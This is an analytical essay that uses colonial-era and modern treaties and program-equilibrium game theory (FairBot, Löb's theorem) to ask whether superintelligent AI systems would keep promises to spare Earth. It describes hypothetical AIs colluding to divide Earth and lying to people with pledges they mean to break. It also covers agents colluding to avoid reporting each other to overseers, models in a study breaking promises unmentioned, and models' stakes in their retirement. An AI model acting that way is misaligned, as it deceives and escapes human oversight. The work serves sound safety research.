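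Siam survived because Britain and France would each have lost more than they gained by dividing it. Suppose each rival would gain 5 from its share of the country but lose 8 to garrisons and the risk of war along a shared border. Each would end up with 5 − 8 = −3, so both would prefer to leave the country alone.

A waiver does not require equal gains. If one system gains 5 from taking some territory and the other loses 1 by allowing it, any compensation worth between 1 and 5 leaves both better off. France gave Britain concessions in the New Hebrides in return for the Leeward Islands. In 1890 each empire wanted an island, so each could recognise the other's claim while giving up little it valued.

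Both systems must agree to waive the pledge, so people need to persuade only one of them to refuse. If the systems cannot compensate each other, people could offer one of them something worth slightly more than the 5 it would gain by dividing Earth. If they can, the other system could offer it up to its own gain of 5, and people would have to offer more than 10. A system that cares about people might refuse anything its rival could offer, so an aligned system would be a valuable party to such a pledge, as long as it stayed aligned and strong enough for its refusal to matter.

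### Rights for a country that did not sign

International law covers this situation in Articles 34 to 37 of the Vienna Convention, which deal with countries outside a treaty. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, drafted the convention.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates duties or rights for a state outside the treaty only with that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept a duty expressly and in writing, so Britain and France could not have bound the United States over Hawaii by wording their pledge differently. A right is easier to create, because Article 36 presumes the outside state's assent if the parties intend to grant the right and nothing indicates otherwise. Under Article 37, the parties cannot then revoke the right if they meant it to be irrevocable without that state's consent.

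These rules protect rights, but a country can benefit from a treaty without having any right under it. Without a right, it can't invoke the treaty itself and has to hope that a party will. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) quotes a 1932 judgment that nobody should lightly presume that a treaty was meant to create an actual right. The commission also agreed unanimously that the parties may cancel or change a provision creating such a right until the outside state has assented.

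The convention does not apply to treaties made before it came into force, but by its standards the four pledges probably gave the local rulers a benefit but not a right. In each pledge, Britain and France made promises "reciprocally" or "to one another", and none of the texts lets a local ruler invoke it or veto its cancellation. Under Article 54, the parties may end such a treaty at any time if they all agree.

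AI systems could write a better pledge. It could say that the systems owe the promise to humanity, that any government may invoke it, and that they may not change or end it without the consent of a named body. People could publicly accept this right on the first day, before the systems could reconsider. If the two systems later released each other without that consent, a court applying similar rules would hold the release invalid. But no court could make two superintelligences obey, so they could still divide Earth even if people had a good legal case against them. Even if people had signed the pledge, their signature alone would not have protected them, as Native American nations found with treaties they had signed.

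A right of this kind might still help by turning a quiet cancellation into an obvious breach. If other systems then refused to trust either party, and each lost more than 5 as a result, dividing Earth would no longer be worthwhile. The history of Britain and France gives little reason to expect this. After trading away the Leeward Islands and Zanzibar, they kept making agreements with each other, including the 1904 settlement that ended much of their colonial rivalry. Each had learned that the other would abandon a promise about a weaker people when both gained by it, but this gave neither a reason to fear being cheated itself. An AI system might draw the same conclusion about its rival, unless a third system expected to be the next one the pair divided.

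### A later AI that never joined

Two AI systems that would never release each other from a pledge to leave Earth alone could still end up in the position of Britain and France in Hawaii. A third system, built by another company or run from stolen weights, might appear a year later, having promised nothing. The first two could have kept their word and still left Earth and its factories undefended. They might resist the newcomer while Earth's industry could make it dangerous to them, but they would have less reason to later. Britain and France did not fight the United States when it annexed Hawaii.

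The two systems could ask the newcomer to join their pledge, as Germany joined the Zanzibar pledge. It would probably agree while it was weak, when it gave up nothing by promising, but the others could not be sure what it would do once it was strong. They could also prevent anyone from building a third system, as the treaty in Veld's scenario is meant to do, but that takes inspections and control over chips as well as a promise about territory. A duty to defend Earth against newcomers would address the problem more directly, but it would make the two systems guarantors, a role that Britain and France avoided in all four pledges.

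A successor system might claim that its predecessor's promise doesn't bind it. States face the same problem when their governments change. King Louis-Philippe's minister in London signed the 1847 pledge, and by 1880 France had been through a republic, an empire and another republic, yet its government still accepted that the flag on Raiatea was a breach. A state passes its treaties on to the next government partly because other states insist on it. If the rival AI systems let a retrained system count as a new one, either could escape its pledge by retraining.

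A system might also deliberately train a separate AI that had signed nothing, supply it with factories, and express regret when that AI took Earth. The old treaties partly guarded against such tricks. The 1847 declaration stopped Britain and France from recognising a Tahitian ruler's claim to the neighbouring islands, and the 1896 declaration barred either from making a separate deal that let a third power into central Siam. A pledge about Earth would have to cover every system that a party builds, trains or equips, and a rival would need some way to find out who had built each system.

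## Guarantees that the protected country signed: Belgium, China and Ukraine

Britain and France never asked Hawaii or Siam to sign their promises, but Belgium, China and Ukraine each signed an agreement in which stronger powers promised to respect its territory. In all three cases, one of those powers later invaded. The agreements differed in what they required the other signatories to do after an invasion.

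### Belgium: five guarantors and one army

In 1830 Belgium broke away from the Netherlands. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia held a conference in London, mainly to avoid a European war over the new country. In January 1831 they promised not to seek territory or exclusive influence in Belgium and decided that it would be permanently neutral.

The Belgians objected that this interfered in their internal affairs, and left neutrality out of their own draft treaty. The powers declared their terms final. In a note of November 1831, Belgium's envoy accepted what he called the "hard and onerous conditions" that the conference had imposed. *The Neutrality of Belgium* (Fuehr, 1915) quotes this note in defending Germany's side in the First World War. Fuehr therefore had a motive to make Belgium's consent look weak, but the quoted words are the Belgian envoy's.

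The final treaty, of 19 April 1839, names Belgium as a party. In the extracts in Hansard (1914), the treaty makes Belgium an "independent and perpetually neutral State", requires it to be neutral towards all other states, and places these terms under the guarantee of the five monarchs. The extracts don't specify what a guarantor has to do, or whether it must act if the others do not. In July 1870 the MP Sir Henry Bulwer argued in the Commons that each power had bound itself separately over Belgium, so one power's failure did not release the rest. He contrasted this with Luxembourg's collective guarantee. Lord Stanley had suggested that if one guarantor of Luxembourg broke its word, the others might not have to make up for it (Hansard), in which case the guarantee would be weakest when Luxembourg needed it.

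France and Prussia had just gone to war, and newspapers had published a draft treaty under which Prussia would have helped France take Belgium. Two of the guarantors had therefore at least discussed waiving the guarantee between themselves. The British prime minister, William Gladstone, decided not to rely on the 1839 treaty alone and signed a new treaty with each side. In the French treaty, reproduced in The London Gazette as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, Britain promised to join France in defending Belgium if the Germans violated its neutrality. The German treaty was the same with the names reversed. Whichever army entered Belgium first would therefore have had to fight Britain as well, and neither army entered.

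Gladstone told the Commons that under the 1839 treaty Britain might have had to act without a promise of support, but the new treaties ensured it would have an ally. He had not asked Belgium to sign them, partly because a refusal by France or Prussia would have left Belgium in an awkward position. He added that Belgium had not been a party in 1839 either, but the text of that treaty contradicts this. When one MP asked what would happen if France and Prussia both invaded, Gladstone answered, "We rely on the faith of these parties" (Hansard). He also rejected the view that a guarantee binds every guarantor whatever its circumstances.

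The new treaties expired a year after the peace, and in 1914 Britain had only the 1839 guarantee to consider. On 29 July one minister wrote in his journal that the Cabinet had discussed whether the guarantee was joint or several, and whether it bound Britain if others ignored it. According to Young's *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914*, the Cabinet concluded that the matter was "rather one of policy than of legal obligation". Six days later Britain went to war after Germany invaded Belgium.

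### The promise and the Channel

Britain had reasons to fight apart from the treaty. On 2 August the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the German ambassador that Britain would probably stay out if Germany did not invade Belgium and did not send its fleet into the Channel to attack France (From the Heart of Europe's *Asquith’s notes, 2 August 1914*). The Channel condition did not depend on the guarantee of Belgium. The next day the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the Commons that if France were beaten and Belgium fell, Holland and Denmark might follow, leaving one power in control of the opposite coast. He said that honour and interest both required Britain to act (Hansard (1914)).

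Historians disagree about how much the promise mattered. Lord Morley, who resigned from the Cabinet over the war, thought Belgium was mainly an excuse for helping France. The London Review of Books' *A Scrap of Paper* reviews a book by Isabel Hull, who argues that the invasion was a major reason for Britain's entry. Young emphasises anger at Germany's offer to restore Belgium's territory after the war if Britain stayed neutral. Ministers found the offer insulting, and he thinks it turned a legal question into one of honour.

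Germany invaded Luxembourg on 2 August, and Britain did not declare war in response. But Luxembourg had a weaker guarantee than Belgium and no coast, so its case does not show whether the guarantee or the coast made the difference for Belgium. The Cabinet's discussion on 29 July suggests that the guarantee alone would not have been enough. It is also unclear whether Britain's interest alone would have been enough, since four ministers offered to resign even with Belgium under threat, though two later changed their minds.

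By 4 August Britain was also the only one of the five guarantors with much choice left. Germany, Prussia's successor, was the invader, Austria was its ally, and France and Russia were already at war with Germany. The British army could not keep the Germans out, and they occupied nearly all of Belgium for four years before it regained its independence.

### China: a duty to communicate

The United States, Japan, the British Empire and five other powers signed a treaty with China in Washington on 6 February 1922. The eight promised to respect China's sovereignty, independence and territory, and not to exploit its weakness by seeking special privileges. Article II barred the parties from making agreements with one another that would infringe those principles, which ruled out private bargains of the sort that Britain and France had made over Siam. ibiblio's *Treaty Series No. 723* (1922) has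 the full text.

*Directory and Chronicle 1927* (1927) records that China had refused to sign an earlier resolution at the same conference because it thought signing a document about itself was inappropriate. China did sign the treaty and accepted duties under it, including a ban on unfair discrimination on its railways.

No power promised to defend China. Article VII required only "full and frank communication" among the parties concerned if any party thought a situation involved the treaty. If Japan took Chinese territory, the seven other powers could therefore comply with the treaty by doing no more than discussing it.

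In September 1931 Japanese troops seized the Manchurian city of Mukden. On the 19th the Chinese diplomat Wellington Koo suggested an appeal to the League of Nations, or talks under the 1922 treaty at America's initiative (Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*). Japan went on to occupy Manchuria and set up a state there, Manchukuo. A League inquiry refused to recognise it because it violated China's territorial integrity and hence the treaty. The League adopted the inquiry's report in 1933, and Japan's delegation walked out. A truce left Japan in control of Manchuria (Office of the Historian's *Mukden Incident*).

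In February 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, drafted a joint statement under Article VII of the treaty and discussed it with the British foreign secretary (ibiblio's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland* (1932)). Later that month he published a letter to an American senator instead. He pointed out that the United States had given up its lead in battleships, and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortifications, partly because of the treaty's "self-denying covenants" about China (Teaching American History's *Letter to Senator Borah*). He was hinting that the United States might reconsider these concessions if Japan ignored its promise about China, which gave Japan another reason to keep it. But to enforce that promise, the United States would have needed the ships and bases it had given up in exchange.

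Full-scale war between Japan and China began in July 1937, and in November the parties met in Brussels under Article VII. Japan declined to come, saying that it was acting purely in self-defence and that the treaty therefore did not apply (Papers Past). In their final declaration, the governments reaffirmed the treaty's principles, urged a ceasefire and suspended the conference so that they could "explore all peaceful methods" of settling the war (ibiblio's *Declaration Adopted by the Conference at Brussels On November 24, 1937* (1937)). The conference never met again. A newspaper reported that Koo accepted the declaration but deplored the lack of concerted action (Papers Past's *U.S. Delegate Leaving*).

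The American delegate, Norman Davis, had instructions that neither provided for pressure on Japan nor ruled out discussing it. President Roosevelt had told him that somebody must find a practical way to check Japan's conquests, but the main method Roosevelt suggested was moral pressure. In his *Report of the United States Delegate to the Conference at Brussels*, Davis (1937) listed the conference's outstanding achievements, including an exchange of views among 19 governments and a demonstration that Japan was unwilling to be conciliated.

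### Ukraine: assurances for warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. The new government agreed to give them up but wanted a guarantee in return, meaning an ally's commitment to defend Ukraine. None of the nuclear powers would offer one, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Ukraine got assurances instead. An assurance is mostly a promise about the promiser's own conduct, so a state can keep it even if somebody else destroys the country that received it.

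The United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994. They committed themselves to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it (Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*). They also agreed to seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". If a question arose about any of these commitments, they would consult (OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*). If Ukraine suffered a conventional invasion, the memorandum therefore required Britain and the United States only to consult. Ukraine already had most of these assurances from the UN Charter and an earlier European agreement (Wikipedia's *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances*).

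In early 2014 Russia seized and annexed Crimea, then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations it had been promised. The British and American foreign ministers went to a meeting in Paris, but Russia's did not attend. President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. On 24 February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country, and the next day it vetoed another resolution. Britain and the United States responded with sanctions, money and many weapons, which was far more than the memorandum required, but they did not send armies to fight, as Britain had for Belgium in 1914.

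Whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent is disputed. The warheads were on its soil, but Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads, missile engineers and a factory that had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, so it might eventually have replaced the Russian controls with its own. But it lacked the plants to make new warheads and depended on Russia to maintain the old ones. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same journal that trying to do so would make Ukraine less safe. If a nuclear force will take two years to become usable, an enemy has a reason to attack before then, as Fearon's model of shifting power predicts. Trying to keep the weapons would also have isolated a poor country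 that badly needed Western help.

Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads. This part of the bargain worked well. The warheads left over about two years, so either side could have stopped if the other did. The promise about borders could not work that way because it had no end date, and Ukraine had nothing more to withhold once the last warheads left in 1996.

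### What the signatures were worth

Because all three countries were parties to their guarantees, they could complain of a breach in their own name, which Siam could not, though complaining did not give them any more soldiers. Belgium's king appealed to Britain, Koo represented China in Brussels, and Ukraine called for consultations.

A public promise also let the other parties ask whether it would be kept. In the last week of July 1914, Grey asked the French and German governments whether they would respect Belgium's neutrality. France said yes. The German foreign minister doubted that he could answer, since any reply might reveal part of the plan of campaign. His response was informative, and Britain got it several days before the invasion. People could regularly ask similar questions of AI systems that had promised to leave Earth alone. A superintelligence would presumably be better at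 lying than a human minister, so the questions would need to be about things that inspectors could check.

The invaders disputed what their promises covered. Germany pleaded military necessity, Japan claimed self-defence, and Russia cited a change of government in Ukraine. An AI system might similarly argue that it had promised to leave the humans of 2030 alone, and that their descendants, many of them with implants or digital copies, were a different party. A good treaty would settle such questions in advance, before either side knew which answer it would want.

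Parties to a treaty also take on duties, which the other side can accuse them of neglecting. After invading Belgium, Germany published papers it had found in Brussels about talks between British and Belgian officers, and presented them as proof that Belgium had already abandoned its neutrality. Beneficiaries who have promised nothing can't be accused of a breach. If people signed a treaty with AI systems, they would probably have to promise not to build a rival superintelligence, and eight billion people would find that promise hard to keep. One secret laboratory might be enough for the systems to declare the treaty void, and a system that wanted out could secretly fund one.

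Whether help arrived depended much less on the text than on the helper's own reasons to resist the invader. Britain had such reasons and went to war for Belgium, although its Cabinet had doubted that it was obliged to. The United States had them too and sent Ukraine rockets, although it was obliged only to consult. The powers that met at Brussels in 1937 also had interests in China, but were not willing to fight Japan for them. Signing does let the protected country refuse a waiver, but a country that gives up real strength for a signature, as Ukraine may have done, needs more than that in return.

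### What people could bring to the table

People's bargaining position with AI systems would be strongest at the start of negotiations. The easiest thing to offer is permission. A developer can refuse to deploy a system, and a government can forbid it. Before deployment, refusal could leave the system with nothing, so it has reason to promise a great deal. But people give permission in exchange for the promise, and once the system has spent a year running factories and copying itself to other countries, withdrawing permission may have no effect.

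Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side does its part early and the other can demand new terms before doing its own. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies this problem in bargaining among AI agents built on language models, and examines whether contracts that the agents write themselves help them cooperate. Its test, CT-Bench, includes cases in which one agent has to accept a loss first for larger benefits later. Written contracts can remove misunderstandings between any two parties, but they would not make a superintelligence do its part once it had received what it was promised.

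People could let the system into one industry at a time, much as Ukraine gave up its warheads in stages, and stop if it broke a condition. They could also insist on approving each successor system, so that they could still refuse deployment after the first system was in use. This works only while each stage leaves people strong enough to refuse the next and the system cannot build its successor without them.

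Control of chips and electricity would last longer. A system that depends on human power stations has something to lose every day, so the L in the condition for keeping a promise stays above zero. But L shrinks relative to the system's total supply as the system adds power of its own. Suppose a system runs on 100 units of power, 60 of which people can switch off, and doubles its own 40 every year. People can cut off 60 per cent of its supply at the start, 43 per cent after one year, 27 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If taking Earth would be worth a tenth of its supply, and there is an even chance that people would manage to cut the power, then they need to be able to cut off at least 20 per cent. Unless the system has some other reason to keep its promise, the promise fails during the third year.

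People could slow this by keeping the system from controlling chip factories, but they would give up much of what they wanted from it. They would also have to control the switch as well as own it. Ukraine had warheads that it could not launch without codes held in Moscow. Similarly, a company might own a data centre whose locks, cooling and security all run on software that the AI system wrote.

### An aligned AI as guarantor

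Of all the things people might bring to an agreement, an aligned AI has the best chance of lasting, because it could grow along with its rivals. It could also have a better motive than Britain had in 1914. Britain wanted an independent Belgium partly to keep a hostile power away from the Channel, and a change in naval technology or alliances could have weakened that interest. An aligned AI would want people to be safe for their own sake, wherever industry moved. Elara-3 has this motive when it negotiates for the human side in Veld's scenario.

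For the guarantee to last, the AI and all its successors must stay aligned and keep up with rivals that may be growing faster because they don't care what they damage. The AI also needs allies or a very large lead. If two rivals combined against it, it would be in the position that worried Gladstone in 1870.

A guarantor may also be unwilling to act, as the Cabinet's doubts on 29 July 1914 showed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as commitment devices, carrying out actions that depend on complicated conditions. A guarantor designed to retaliate after any seizure of Earth would do so without debating whether its obligation was joint or several, and a rival that could verify the design would have good reason to believe the threat. But the report also warns that such commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and can enable extortion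 and brinkmanship. If the guarantor mistook an industrial accident for a seizure, it might be impossible to stop the retaliation.

Even a successful defence could be terrible for the people it was meant to protect. Much of the war Britain joined for Belgium's sake was fought on Belgian soil, and two superintelligences fighting over Earth could easily kill everyone on it, whichever of them won. Gladstone's 1870 treaties only obliged Britain to fight within Belgium, and one MP mocked him for promising not to strike the enemy where it was most vulnerable. The MP's objection is much stronger in Earth's case. A guarantor should be free to respond by destroying the invader's solar collectors near Mercury, and should preferably keep its weapons there too. That would give the invader something to lose without turning Earth into the battlefield, although the invader could still threaten to kill the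 eight billion people living there.

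## Agreements between programs that can read each other

On 29 July 1914 Germany could not tell whether Britain would fight for Belgium, and the British Cabinet itself had not decided. AI systems might avoid this problem because a rival could in principle read their software and work out what they will do. If two systems could each see that the other would keep a pledge to leave Earth alone, neither would need a guarantor or a long record of good behaviour.

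Game theorists study such agreements with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two AI systems share a border in space, and each can respect it ("cooperate") or attack ("defect"). If both respect it, each gets 2. If both attack, each gets 0. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its victim loses 1. Attacking gets a system 1 more whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0 when they could have had 2.

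In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits something else, the program defects and that player gets 0 at best. The two can therefore cooperate without a court or later rounds in which to retaliate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that other researchers had described programs like this before Tennenholtz. States have never had this option, because a government cannot show a rival exactly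 how it will make its future decisions.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant change to a copy, perhaps an added comment, is enough to make the original defect against it. Two AI systems from different companies would have no identical code to recognise. Reading each other's code also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is still a program equilibrium.

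### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues designed a program called FairBot that responds to what the other program does, not how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. It uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also be used to describe programs and proofs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

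When two FairBots meet, each finds the proof it is searching for, even though each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem is about claims of the form "if S has a proof, then S is true". Even a reliable system of mathematics, such as Peano Arithmetic, can prove such a claim only if it can also prove S itself.

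For two FairBots, F and G, the argument runs as follows.

1. Let A be the statement that F cooperates with G, and B the statement that G cooperates with F.

2. G looks for a proof of A and cooperates if it finds one. So if A has a proof, B is true. For the same reason, if B has a proof, A is true. Both facts follow from the code, and Peano Arithmetic can prove them.

3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 2, both statements would then be true.

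4. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.

5. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove "A and B". F and G each find the proof they were looking for, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true", and suppose L has a proof. Peano Arithmetic can then prove both L and that L has a proof, so it can prove S. The theorem assumes that if S has a proof, S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This conclusion is L itself, so the argument so far is a proof of L. Since L has a proof, S is true.

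The two programs can use different programming languages and even somewhat different axioms. But the result depends on what FairBot does when its search for a proof fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares FairBot with its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of the mirror image defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier, because Löb's theorem now works in the opposite direction. Against FairBot, the mirror image cooperates while FairBot defects, so the mirror image gets the worst result in the game. Software that checks proofs line by line confirmed these outcomes. An AI system that trusted its rival to spare Earth unless it had proof to the contrary might do just as badly.

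### From short programs to neural networks

A practical FairBot has to stop searching for proofs at some point. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) explains that two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem.

The larger difficulty is that FairBot is a few lines long, while a modern AI system is an enormous table of numbers. Levine writes that even the engineers who design such systems often cannot follow their thinking except by reading the text they produce as they reason. Proof may be an unrealistic standard anyway. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they use proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning and do not expect real AIs to run on proofs. They know of no theorem that someone could prove about an AI in an unpredictable world and that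 would also mean the AI would be good for everyone.

Two superintelligences might not need proof to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight small programs a blurred view of one another and measured its clarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They also varied how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. With that threshold at 80 per cent, mutual defection was the only possible outcome for one set of blurred signals at a clarity of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. A program that had to be certain needed a perfectly clear view. The 0.48 figure applies to those eight programs and can't be used to estimate the figure for real AI systems, but the result suggests that cooperation can appear quite suddenly as systems learn to read each other. A program that acts on a blurred view also loses FairBot's main advantage, because an opponent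 can cheat it.

Language models can already read simple programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Newer models would presumably do better. But these were short programs facing the simplest possible partner, and predicting them is much easier than reading a neural network that may have reasons to hide what it will do.

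Even an AI system that can read a program perfectly has to know that its rival is actually running that program. In Tennenholtz's game, the rules guarantee that the program a player submits is the one that acts. Outside the game, an AI system could show its rival a peaceful program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the game has the same outcomes as if neither could see anything. Two AI systems would therefore have to inspect each other's datacentres and chips as well as their code, and look for copies running somewhere else. The special chips for Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* are an attempt to solve this problem.

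A further difficulty is that an AI may build a successor, and Löb's theorem makes it hard to prove in advance that the successor will keep the pledge. Suppose the successor is designed to act only when it can prove that its action respects the pledge. To trust it in advance, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, Löb's theorem lets the AI do this only for statements it can already prove, but a successor is meant to work out things the AI can't. The AI could give its successor weaker axioms, but then every generation would reason from weaker axioms than the last. A real system would probably settle for strong evidence that its successor will keep the pledge, which could still turn out to be wrong.

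### Why an AI might keep its word to a rival and break it to people

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to overcome these difficulties with each other, but they think a young AI's deal with people would fail even if both sides badly needed it. In one version of their example, a reckless competitor is two months from building another AI that would kill everyone and destroy the young AI. Even if the young AI can bind itself, people cannot tell whether it has done so, is lying, or is mistaken about what it will become, so they have to refuse the deal and both sides lose.

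Besides being honest with everyone or with no one, the AI could keep its deals only with those who can tell an AI that keeps deals from one that breaks them. Yudkowsky and Soares's used-car salesman might likewise be honest only with mechanics. The AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked.

They argue that it would help if people could look at a young AI and see how the later superintelligence would choose. People would also have to refuse to release any AI that was going to break its word. An AI that could go either way would then have a reason to become one that keeps its word, because people would release only those AIs. If people were so impatient that they would have released it anyway, the superintelligence can see that its promise made no difference to their decision, so it has no reason to keep the promise.

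Another program from the 2014 paper, PrudentBot, shows how this might look from the AI's side. Barasz and colleagues designed it to correct what they saw as a fault in FairBot, which cooperates with a program that always cooperates even though it could safely exploit that program. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, but it defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. People who cannot read AI systems have to trust both those that would keep a promise and those that would break it, or refuse both. If they trust both, they fail PrudentBot's second test, and an AI that followed the same rule would defect against them.

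A result from Duclaux and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If just one player can change its behaviour without the other noticing, in any equilibrium without randomness that player does whatever suits it best, given what the other does. An AI that people cannot read is in this position, so its promise to them adds nothing to the reasons it already had. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore hard to answer while people cannot read the systems they deal with.

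### Two AIs that can read each other and people who can read neither

Suppose systems A and B can read each other perfectly, and people can read neither. The two systems have three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the border in space and spare Earth | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Keep the border in space and divide Earth | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| War | 60 | 60 | 0 |

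Each system can submit a program that keeps an agreement if it can prove that the other program will too, and fights otherwise. Either kind of peace is then stable, because a system that breaks it ends up in a war worth only 60. A clause that protects people is therefore as enforceable as the border, but A and B both prefer the agreement without it.

A and B might still publicly announce the clause protecting Earth and human property without intending to keep it, perhaps to get the use of people's factories for a few years. People would see two signatures either way, so they could not tell from the signatures whether the systems meant it. A and B would each read in the other's code that it planned to respect the border between them but drop the clause, and this would not alarm either of them.

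A state that sees a rival betray others might fear for its own border. But B can read A, so it can already see that A breaks its word only to those who cannot read it. B therefore learns nothing new from the betrayal. The better two AI systems can read each other, the less either needs to care about the other's reputation.

Now suppose A cares about people and values their keeping Earth at 20. Sparing Earth is then worth 120 to A, and dividing it is worth 105. B still prefers dividing it (105) to sparing it (100). A can offer B a slice of space worth 6, which leaves A with 114 and B with 106, so both do better than if they had divided Earth. A could instead submit a program that goes to war unless B provably spares Earth, and B would do better to comply than to fight. But B could submit a program that goes to war unless A agrees to divide Earth, and A would have the same reason to give way.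 If both submitted such programs, they would go to war, so it is safer for A to offer the slice of space.

Dividing Earth gains the two systems 5 each, or 10 together. If they can pay each other, they will keep the clause when the values they place on people keeping Earth add up to more than 10. That requires at least one system to value it at more than 5, and so to prefer sparing Earth to taking its own share. If neither does, programs and payments can't preserve the clause. Even if one does, that may not be enough. If A values people keeping Earth at 7 and B doesn't care, paying B the 5 it wants would leave A with 2, less than the 5 it would get from dividing Earth. This is the problem of mutual waiver again, and reading each other's code makes it easier for the two systems to agree on a price.

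Levine warns that AI agents able to read one another could collude against people in ways that people can neither match nor detect. Duclaux and colleagues share this worry. They study the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation in it can represent two AIs agreeing not to report each other to their overseers, and they suggest that developers control how much such agents can learn about one another. That precaution would also stop a system that cares about people from making a binding agreement with its rival to spare Earth. Whether people should want AI systems to read each other therefore depends on whether at least one of the systems cares about people, which people cannot tell.

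### Deals with early AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a promise that has to last until the AI is a superintelligence, and they accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. Many useful deals would finish much sooner, while people can still switch the system off. For example, a misaligned model could admit what it wants, or report another model, in return for something that people deliver the following week. In such deals the AI usually does its part first, so it also has to decide whether to trust people.

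Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of getting everything it wants if it keeps quiet. People offer it a reward worth 30 per cent of that if it confesses. If the AI thinks there is a one in five chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 6 per cent, so it keeps quiet. At one in two, the offer is worth 15 per cent, so it confesses. A human reputation for keeping such promises could therefore matter a good deal. But the offer has to come early, because once the AI has a 40 per cent chance of success by keeping quiet, it will turn down the same reward even if the reward is certain.

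People have not been very honest in their dealings with AI so far. In 2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some of them treated this as an ordinary prompting trick and never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is wrong, although they doubt that ChatGPT is conscious. They think people should deal fairly with anything that can talk and make choices that depend on what others do, and that safety researchers should not make false promises to models even in experiments. They add that people who expect a superintelligence to betray them should refuse a deal rather than agree and then cheat first.

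Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they had. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. The Decoder pointed out that the company does not commit to acting on models' preferences in every case. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available as an exception and has made no similar commitment for future models.

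The models gave nothing in return for these commitments, so they are not deals. The models cannot check that Anthropic still has their weights, and could do nothing if the company deleted them, though legal rights for AI systems might change that. Anthropic calls the step small and cheap. But a model that expects its weights to survive has slightly less to lose by being honest, and future models may learn from their training data whether the company kept its word. A commitment like this is most valuable if people have already kept it for years when they need someone to believe it.

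All this could make early AI systems more willing to help people understand and control later ones, but it gives a superintelligence no new reason to leave Earth alone. People might still be able to ask an AI they have good reason to trust to read the others for them. That AI would have to be honest and able to understand systems that may be more capable than it is. But people would have to judge only one system, perhaps one whose work they had been able to check for years.

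### How language models treat their own promises

Several teams have tested whether today's models do what they say. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six standard games in groups of three to five. The researchers assigned each model a public promise, showed it the other players' promises, and let it choose its action in private. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning. But the models had not chosen these promises, which may partly explain why they broke them so often.

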